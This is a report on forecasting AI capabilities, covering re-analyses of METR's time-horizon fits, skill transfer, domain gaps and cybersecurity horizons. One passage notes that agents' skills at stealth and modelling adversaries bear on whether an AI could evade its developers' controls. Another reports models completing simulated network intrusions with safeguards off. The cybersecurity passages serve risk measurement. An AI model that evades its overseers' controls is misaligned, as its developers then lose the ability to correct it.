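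These results fit neither of Burnham's extreme worlds. Training on one subject often helps with others, which should not happen if every skill is separate. But it improves other subjects less than the one trained on, the effect varies by subject, and it sometimes makes performance worse. Thomson's theory fits better, although it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of partial transfer.

### From small open models to the frontier

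All these experiments need models that researchers can retrain, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't make that easy. The largest model in their study had 14 billion parameters. Huan and colleagues also examined existing models of up to 32 billion parameters, and calculated the average relative gain outside mathematics as a percentage of the relative gain in mathematics. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, the figures were 60% on other reasoning tasks and 77% on tasks that need little reasoning. For a 32-billion-parameter one, they were 16% and −7%. Because the two models had different training recipes, this doesn't show that transfer shrinks with size, but it doesn't support the hope that transfer grows either.

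Leading developers also train for much longer than Huan did, and on many subjects. Huan's reinforcement learning lasted 140 steps on one subject, which may be enough to draw out existing skills but not to teach many new ones. Developers spend heavily on specialised practice tasks for particular industries. Burnham considers this stronger evidence that skills have to be trained separately than anything in the score tables, but not conclusive, because training on those tasks could also transfer well.

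Familiarity with test formats probably matters less for frontier models on well-known benchmarks, since their developers have given them plenty of practice. It could matter more on unusual tasks, including dangerous ones that no developer trains for. The experiments provide little evidence about long tasks of that kind, because most of them used short questions with one right answer. Wang and Heckel's majority vote also doesn't suit code, where two correct programs can look very different.

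An index can rise by the same amount for different reasons, and for a forecaster the reason matters as much as the size of the rise. If a developer pretrained a larger model on more text, the train-before-test results suggest that potential rose on most tasks, including some that nobody measured. If the rise came from extra training on mathematics and code, the transfer experiments suggest a smaller and less certain gain on other tasks.

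## Re-analyses of the time-horizon data

METR publishes its test results and code, so anyone can refit the time horizon and see how much it depends on METR's choices. Since the start of 2026, METR staff and several outsiders have done this. They broadly agree on how fast horizons have grown, but their estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of two.

### The fitted curve

Each AI attempts every task several times, and METR fits a separate curve to its passes and failures:

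p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, σ is the logistic function, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. Unlike in the two-parameter model from educational testing, the slope belongs to the AI instead of the task. A computer chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

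An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so at that point β(log h − log t) = log 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. These values of h and β are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Another model with the same 12-hour horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Both have the same headline figure, but the second is much more dependable on tasks of an hour or two.

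The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR says that better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. The same formula would put the 99% horizon of the 12-hour model at about 20 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks at every length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

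### From 170 tasks to horizons of 27 hours

The original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They came from HCAST, RE-Bench (a set of long AI research tasks), and a set of very short tasks that METR wrote so it could also measure old, weak models. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had reached about an hour.

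In early 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. METR compared the two versions:

| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more that METR timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
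| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 had not changed, but the new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so the implied growth in horizons rose from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time measured from 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

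The starting date affects the doubling time more than the suite does. Version 1.1 gives 197 days if the trend line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. A doubling time quoted without its suite and starting date therefore leaves out most of what determines it.

The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty, but not enough. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, models were so close to the top of the suite that METR put a notice on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour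 tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR released results on new, harder tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The report also contains a separate index, the MCI, with its own modelling method. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that call for judgement, at which models remain weaker than at coding. The 27 hours and the 12 hours that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 come from different task suites, and the previous change of suite changed GPT-5's estimated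 horizon by 55%.

### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much its estimates depend on the way it analyses the data. The study followed a mistake in METR's software, which until 3 March had penalised large values of β (regularisation) and so made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of older models changed less.

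The study also shows that improving a model's results can shorten its 50% time horizon. METR took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

This happens because the fit heavily penalises failures that the curve predicts are very unlikely. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the AI fails, that attempt adds ln(0.001) = −6.9 to the log-likelihood, which the fit maximises. A failure at a predicted 50% adds only −0.7. A few careless mistakes on one-minute tasks therefore have a large influence on the fit and flatten the whole curve. The following table compares two curves with slopes chosen to reproduce METR's results approximately.

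| Length of task | With the real failures (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Without failures on short tasks (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves cross at about five and a half hours. The flatter curve predicts more failures on shorter tasks and more successes on longer ones. Many results on long tasks would show which curve is right at 12 hours, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours and few are close to that length. The horizon therefore depends partly on how often the AI fails trivial tasks. METR found a substantial effect only for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon was then closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

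METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, some gave all AIs the same slope, and some made no assumption about the shape of the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Of these methods, a logistic curve with one slope for all AIs best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each AI mostly adds noise. If two models have equal 50% horizons, a difference between their 80% horizons may therefore be mostly noise.

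None of these curves describes how an AI comes to fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a model in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human takes. The two methods ranked the AIs in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

### Thirty-four public tasks

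About 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. A developer could train on them, deliberately or not, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, up or down. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at other tasks of that kind.

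METR's explanation, that a few tasks can change a horizon substantially, seems more likely than leaked answers. But that sensitivity is a problem for anyone using the horizon as a general measure of software skill. Nearly five of the twelve hours depended on one specialised strength, and a suite with no optimisation tasks, or twice as many, would have been equally defensible. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in the horizon. Its published intervals allow for this, which is why they often span a factor of two in each direction.

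### Errors in the human times

The published intervals do not allow for errors in the task length, t. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid human times. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four.

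Random errors of this size bias the time horizons. METR's longest listed tasks tend to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. If a task listed at 24 hours really takes 8, an AI that completes it is still credited with a 24-hour task. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on the long tasks. The errors lower the 80% horizons, because an AI that fails a two-hour task listed at 20 minutes appears to have failed an easy one.

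METR estimated the size of the effect in two ways. The simpler was to cap every task at 8 hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The other, called SIMEX, adds extra random error to the human times, records how the horizons respond, and extrapolates back to the case of no error. SIMEX lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only. The extrapolation is shaky, because when METR added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled. Overall, METR guesses that a correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

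Including failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Combined with a 30% reduction for random error, that would leave a model's horizon between 0.90 and 1.03 times its published value. The two corrections may not simply multiply, but the example is a reason not to assume that METR's horizons are too long just because most of METR's own alternative analyses produced shorter ones.

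### Why the doubling time is more robust

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks through to the horizons and the trend. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

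If METR's testers were slow and every task really took half as long as recorded, every horizon would halve. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move down by one doubling and its slope would stay the same.

Even an error that affects only the newest models has a limited effect on the estimated doubling time, because the trend covers so many doublings. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.7 doublings in about 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is the SIMEX estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, there were 7.0 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. Using the SIMEX estimate therefore lowers the model's horizon by 36% but lengthens the doubling time by only 9%.

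A forecaster can therefore tolerate a large error in the level. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts the date when horizons reach any given length by a little over four months.

Errors that grow with task length could do more damage. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easy ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. In its note on limitations, METR argues that even this kind of error would not change the long-run doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. It accepts a narrower criticism from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so consistently wrong estimates could distort the apparent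 acceleration of progress in 2025.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, another refit, covered 18 models and also found a doubling time of roughly four months. Its method assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. These checks all reuse METR's tasks, so their agreement does not show that a different suite would give the same answer. The change to version 1.1 moved the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

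### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log t in the formula with a curve f(log t) that can bend but never falls, and estimated its shape from the data. Their fuller model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, both individually and by family.

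The difficulty of tasks for AI rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

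Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only one unit in total. If an AI developer's models gain one unit of ability every four months, their time horizon goes from 1 minute to 2 minutes, then to 30 minutes, then to an hour. The chart shows a sudden leap in the middle, although ability has risen at a constant rate.

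METR's published chart has no such leap, because the straight line it assumes smooths out the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's ability without using minutes or hours. Once rescaled to fit METR's axis, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability on this suite, but its labels in minutes are unreliable in the flat stretch. The ECI has the same difficulty with units, and using human time only partly solves it.

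The evidence for the flexible curve is good but not overwhelming. Its estimates beat METR's on all twelve scores that Nguyen and Fithian used to test predictions on held-out task families. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and for most individual AIs the improvement could be due to chance. The two approaches give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the result barely changes current horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than a day. If the curve has another flat stretch at, say, 50 to 500 hours, horizons will rise quickly through that range, and if it has a steep one, they will appear to stall.

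### Trends that fit the past equally well

A Bayesian re-analysis from early 2026 tested how much METR's results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reveal about the future. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to METR's steady doubling of the time horizon. Two curved upwards, so that doublings come faster and faster, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, with nearly identical scores for predictive accuracy, but their forecasts were very different. On the curve that levels off, AI almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while on the other three it eventually does.

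METR researchers objected that the analysis left out models from before 2023, and that some of the shapes would fit those models badly. The author then added the older data, and the four shapes still scored similarly. METR defends the exponential trend with its original comparison, in which an exponential fitted horizons from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also points out that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, so small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

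Both positions are reasonable because they concern different alternatives. METR's data clearly rule out horizons that grow by the same number of minutes each year. They are much less able to distinguish steady doubling from doubling that gradually speeds up, and long-range forecasts depend on that distinction. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared trend curves on held-out data and found acceleration in METR's horizons.

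### Two meanings of 80% success

The same Bayesian re-analysis found that the 80% horizon could mean two things. It could be the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, which the author calls the typical horizon. It could also be the length at which the AI succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length, which is the marginal horizon. The two differ because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. In this analysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

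Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, easy, average and hard, with log-odds of success two units apart. An AI with an 80% chance on an average task has a 97% chance on an easy one and a 35% chance on a hard one, so its overall success rate is 71%. One hour is therefore its typical 80% horizon, which is based on average tasks, but its marginal 80% horizon, which is based on all three kinds, is shorter. If the AI's chance on an average task is 50%, its chances on easy and hard tasks are 88% and 12%, and its overall rate is also 50%. The two definitions agree at 50% because easy and hard tasks are equally far from average, and they diverge as the required reliability rises.

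For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the re-analysis put the typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at about 50 seconds, compared with METR's published figure of 15 minutes. Someone handing over a random task of known length needs the marginal horizon, so at first sight METR's 80% figures look far too high.

That conclusion is doubtful. METR researchers replied that their method is already close to the marginal definition, because it fits one curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, and the hard tasks flatten that curve. A statistician who works with METR also used the marginal definition, in a separate Bayesian model, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He thinks the two analyses probably differ because the re-analysis treated estimated task lengths as if people had been timed. Errors in those estimates then look like differences in difficulty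 between tasks of equal length, which lowers the marginal horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore much less certain than the 50% horizon, and analysts disagree about whether METR's 80% figures are too high or too low.

No one disputes that AIs succeed unevenly on tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon at the time of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 AIs. If attempts were independent and METR's curve were right, an AI's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. A "50% chance" therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which tasks an AI can do, and a forecaster learns less about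 a specific task from the horizon than the percentage suggests.

### Limits that METR sets out

METR has been fairly frank about the uncertainty in its estimates. Its researchers put most weight on the slope of the long-run trend, and METR advises in the January 2026 note against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The note gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. Its author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

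Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Using the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, where models struggled to see what was displayed. In some areas the method fails because the time a task takes people barely predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. METR saw this with questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study that found a weak relationship across a wide range of tasks from the labour market. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and its models' success, although price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes.

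Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be graded automatically, like the exercises that developers use for reinforcement learning. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that it scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. The human times come from people with no background in the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire but might take someone who knows the code much less time.

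A horizon of X hours also doesn't mean that a company can delegate every task shorter than X, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double the amount of automation either, since the remaining failures may take people longer to resolve.

Very long horizons may not have a definite meaning. People normally work with colleagues and managers on projects that take months, but as of January 2026, no task in METR's suite involved going back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback an employee would get. METR says its data don't show which interpretation is right.

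## Skills and risks measured separately

A forecaster who wants to predict one skill can measure it directly or infer it from an index. Inferring it works if the skill stays close to the level the index predicts, or differs from it by a steady amount that the forecaster can correct for. It fails if the gap keeps changing or if the skill has little to do with general capability.

### Residuals in the ECI

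Ho and colleagues found that Gemini did better than Claude on GeoBench, relative to their equation's predictions. The pattern reversed on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. They picked these benchmarks because the equation fits them badly, so some of the pattern could be chance.

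Later data from Epoch AI show that recent Claude models still have an advantage in software. But Claude's shortfall in mathematics has nearly disappeared, as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both have mathematics indices within one point of their general ECI.

These gaps are easier to judge when converted to time. At the average pace Ho and colleagues measured, the best models gain roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year, so one point equals three or four weeks of progress and a five-point advantage in a speciality equals about four months. A four-month difference hardly matters in a five-year forecast, but it can determine which of this year's models passes a danger threshold first.

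Residuals probably understate how specialised a model can be, because most models in the data are general-purpose. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. A model built only for hacking could therefore have an unremarkable index value.

Measuring a related skill directly isn't always better than using the index. Ho and colleagues also tried to predict METR's time horizons from single benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. SWE-bench Verified and the time horizons both measure software work, yet the ECI, which includes vision and mathematics, predicted the horizons far better. The samples were small, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that one coding test predicts another just because both involve code.

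### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports much larger gaps. It covers nine existing benchmarks, some far from software.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through a screen or web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
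| Driving (Tesla's software) | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

These horizons are rough. Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. In those cases, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, where each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about e^0.6 = 1.8. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model completes 80% of them. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, and they fall to even after ln(4)/0.6 = 2.3 doublings of task length, so the model's horizon is 10 × 2^2.3, or about 50 minutes. With half that slope, the same score would mean a horizon of about four hours. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the full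 method's, but it couldn't run that check on every benchmark.

Even so, no plausible error of this kind would close a 40- to 100-fold gap. Epoch AI reports in *Where is my ten minute AGI* that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. The horizon for physical work was also short. METR mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee.

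For computer use, a forecaster could still have used the software trend by adding a delay. A fortyfold gap is 5.3 doublings and a hundredfold gap is 6.6, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was 21 to 27 months behind. That only works while the delay stays the same. OSWorld's developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined, and a delay that depends so much on one weakness could shrink quickly once developers fix it. (WebArena, where models can read the underlying text of web pages, had short horizons as well, so clicking wasn't the whole problem.)

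Progress in driving can't be modeled as trailing other skills by a fixed delay. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. The ratio between them grows by a factor of about 28, so an index that averages the two won't describe either accurately.

Time horizons fail in a different way on video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR sensibly doesn't report that figure, since a video's length has little to do with how many steps it takes to answer a question about it.

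METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is decent evidence that capabilities in different fields are improving together, but the choice of fields may have favored this result. Benchmark developers may prefer subjects where they expect progress soon, and these benchmarks mostly omit the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

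### Work that is hard to check

Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check, so models may be better at them than at equally long work that only an expert can judge.

METR has seen this difference repeatedly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar contrast in agents at AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. These weaker skills matter for predicting whether an AI could evade its developers' controls,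 and a software time horizon is a poor measure of them.

In one judgement task in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably, an evaluation can meet that bar without being useful to METR. Grades like these show improvement but don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

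Skill at rating arguments is easier to turn into a number. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including LMCA, a collection of 1,461 arguments against positions in fields such as philosophy and AI safety. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree, the highest achievable score is estimated at about 85.

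*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that combines LMCA, which has 60% of the weight, with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on this index.

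So the model with the highest general index can be the wrong choice for this kind of reasoning, even among models from one company. The index seems to track the overall trend better. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that scores align well with models' general capabilities. Cooper and colleagues found a roughly linear rise since late 2024 and loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. The dataset paper also found that reasoning at length before answering doesn't typically improve a model's ratings, although it helps greatly in mathematics. If a general index rises because models reason for longer, this skill may not improve.

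The Conceptual Reasoning Index loses information in the same way as larger indices. Fable 5 answers 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, so that score can barely rise, while ratings of arguments still have room to improve. The index also omits some skills that are hard for AI. Results from a benchmark based on a complex board game, introduced in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), suggest that models struggle to learn from experience.

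Real research combines work that is easy to check with work that isn't. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. That is a little over five doublings, or about eighteen months at METR's latest pace. The exact factor is doubtful, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and the 80% horizon is the less certain kind. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, subtracting a fixed eighteen months from the index trend would not correct the forecast.

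METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research and development.

### Cybersecurity

Hacking is easier to measure separately than most dangerous skills because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system succeeded. Several groups have therefore estimated time horizons for cybersecurity. Biological risk and persuasion are harder to measure because much depends on what people do with the AI's help.

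*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate that used METR's method on five benchmarks. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon doubled about every 5 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year, and at 4.7 months in February 2026, which implies 5.9-fold growth. Part of the change may come from the starting date, since the February figure counts only from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

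Another estimate comes from the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's results, which cover the same periods as METR's figures for mostly software tasks.

| | Cybersecurity (Lyptus Research) | Mostly software (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 9.8 months | 6.5 months |
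| Doubling time since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 3 hours | About 12 hours |

On these numbers, hacking skill was two doublings behind general software skill and improving more slowly. A forecaster who relied on the software trend would have expected dangerous cyber skills too early.

But the cyber figures are probably too low. Lyptus gave models a budget of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and AISI set a cap of 2.5 million. METR, at least in its original study, gave models enough computing power that more no longer helped. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI set the cap because without it, models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The cap makes it easier to compare models over time, but an attacker with money has no such limit, so the result is a poor estimate of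 the most that an attacker could achieve.

Levels from different studies are also inconsistent with each other. Going from Peters's 6 minutes in June 2025 to Lyptus's 3 hours for a model released in February 2026 would take almost five doublings in eight months. That is about three times as fast as either study's own trend since 2024, so much of the difference must come from the tasks and test conditions.

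AISI also measures whole attacks. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to get from a starting point to a final goal. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models reached the final goal in all their completed runs, but GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

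The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results describe what the models can do rather than what the public could get them to do. That is the right way to test models when forecasting what would happen if someone stole one or removed its safeguards.

An index can rise steadily even when one model never succeeds at a task and the next always does. Suppose a goal requires 30 steps in a row, and failing any step ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time reaches the goal in about 4% of runs (0.9^30), and one that succeeds 99% of the time reaches it in about 74%. Real models can retry failed steps, so this calculation is only an illustration. Still, a modest gain on short tasks can turn almost certain failure at a long attack into likely success. To predict when that will happen, forecasters need to know how difficult the attack is, and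 they can't learn that from a general index that includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

It would also have been hard to derive a date for Zero Energy from averages over easier tasks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose quickly but fairly smoothly, from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the harder ranges, treats the latest progress as a break with the past. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency says that frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

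Comparing models on one skill can be more useful than measuring their absolute level. AISI found that two models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, so if the 4 to 7 month gap also applied to ranges, a model with public weights could solve Zero Energy between about January and April 2027. Nobody has shown that it applies to ranges, and a model can match another on average but fail at long attacks. Still, the estimate is specific enough to test, and it concerns models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

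### Traits that capability does not bring

Hacking skill rises with general capability, even if the timing differs, but some other properties barely follow it. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, it was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Despite this gap, Carbon entered the firm's Intelligence Index in first place in late October, and Astra took second place in November.

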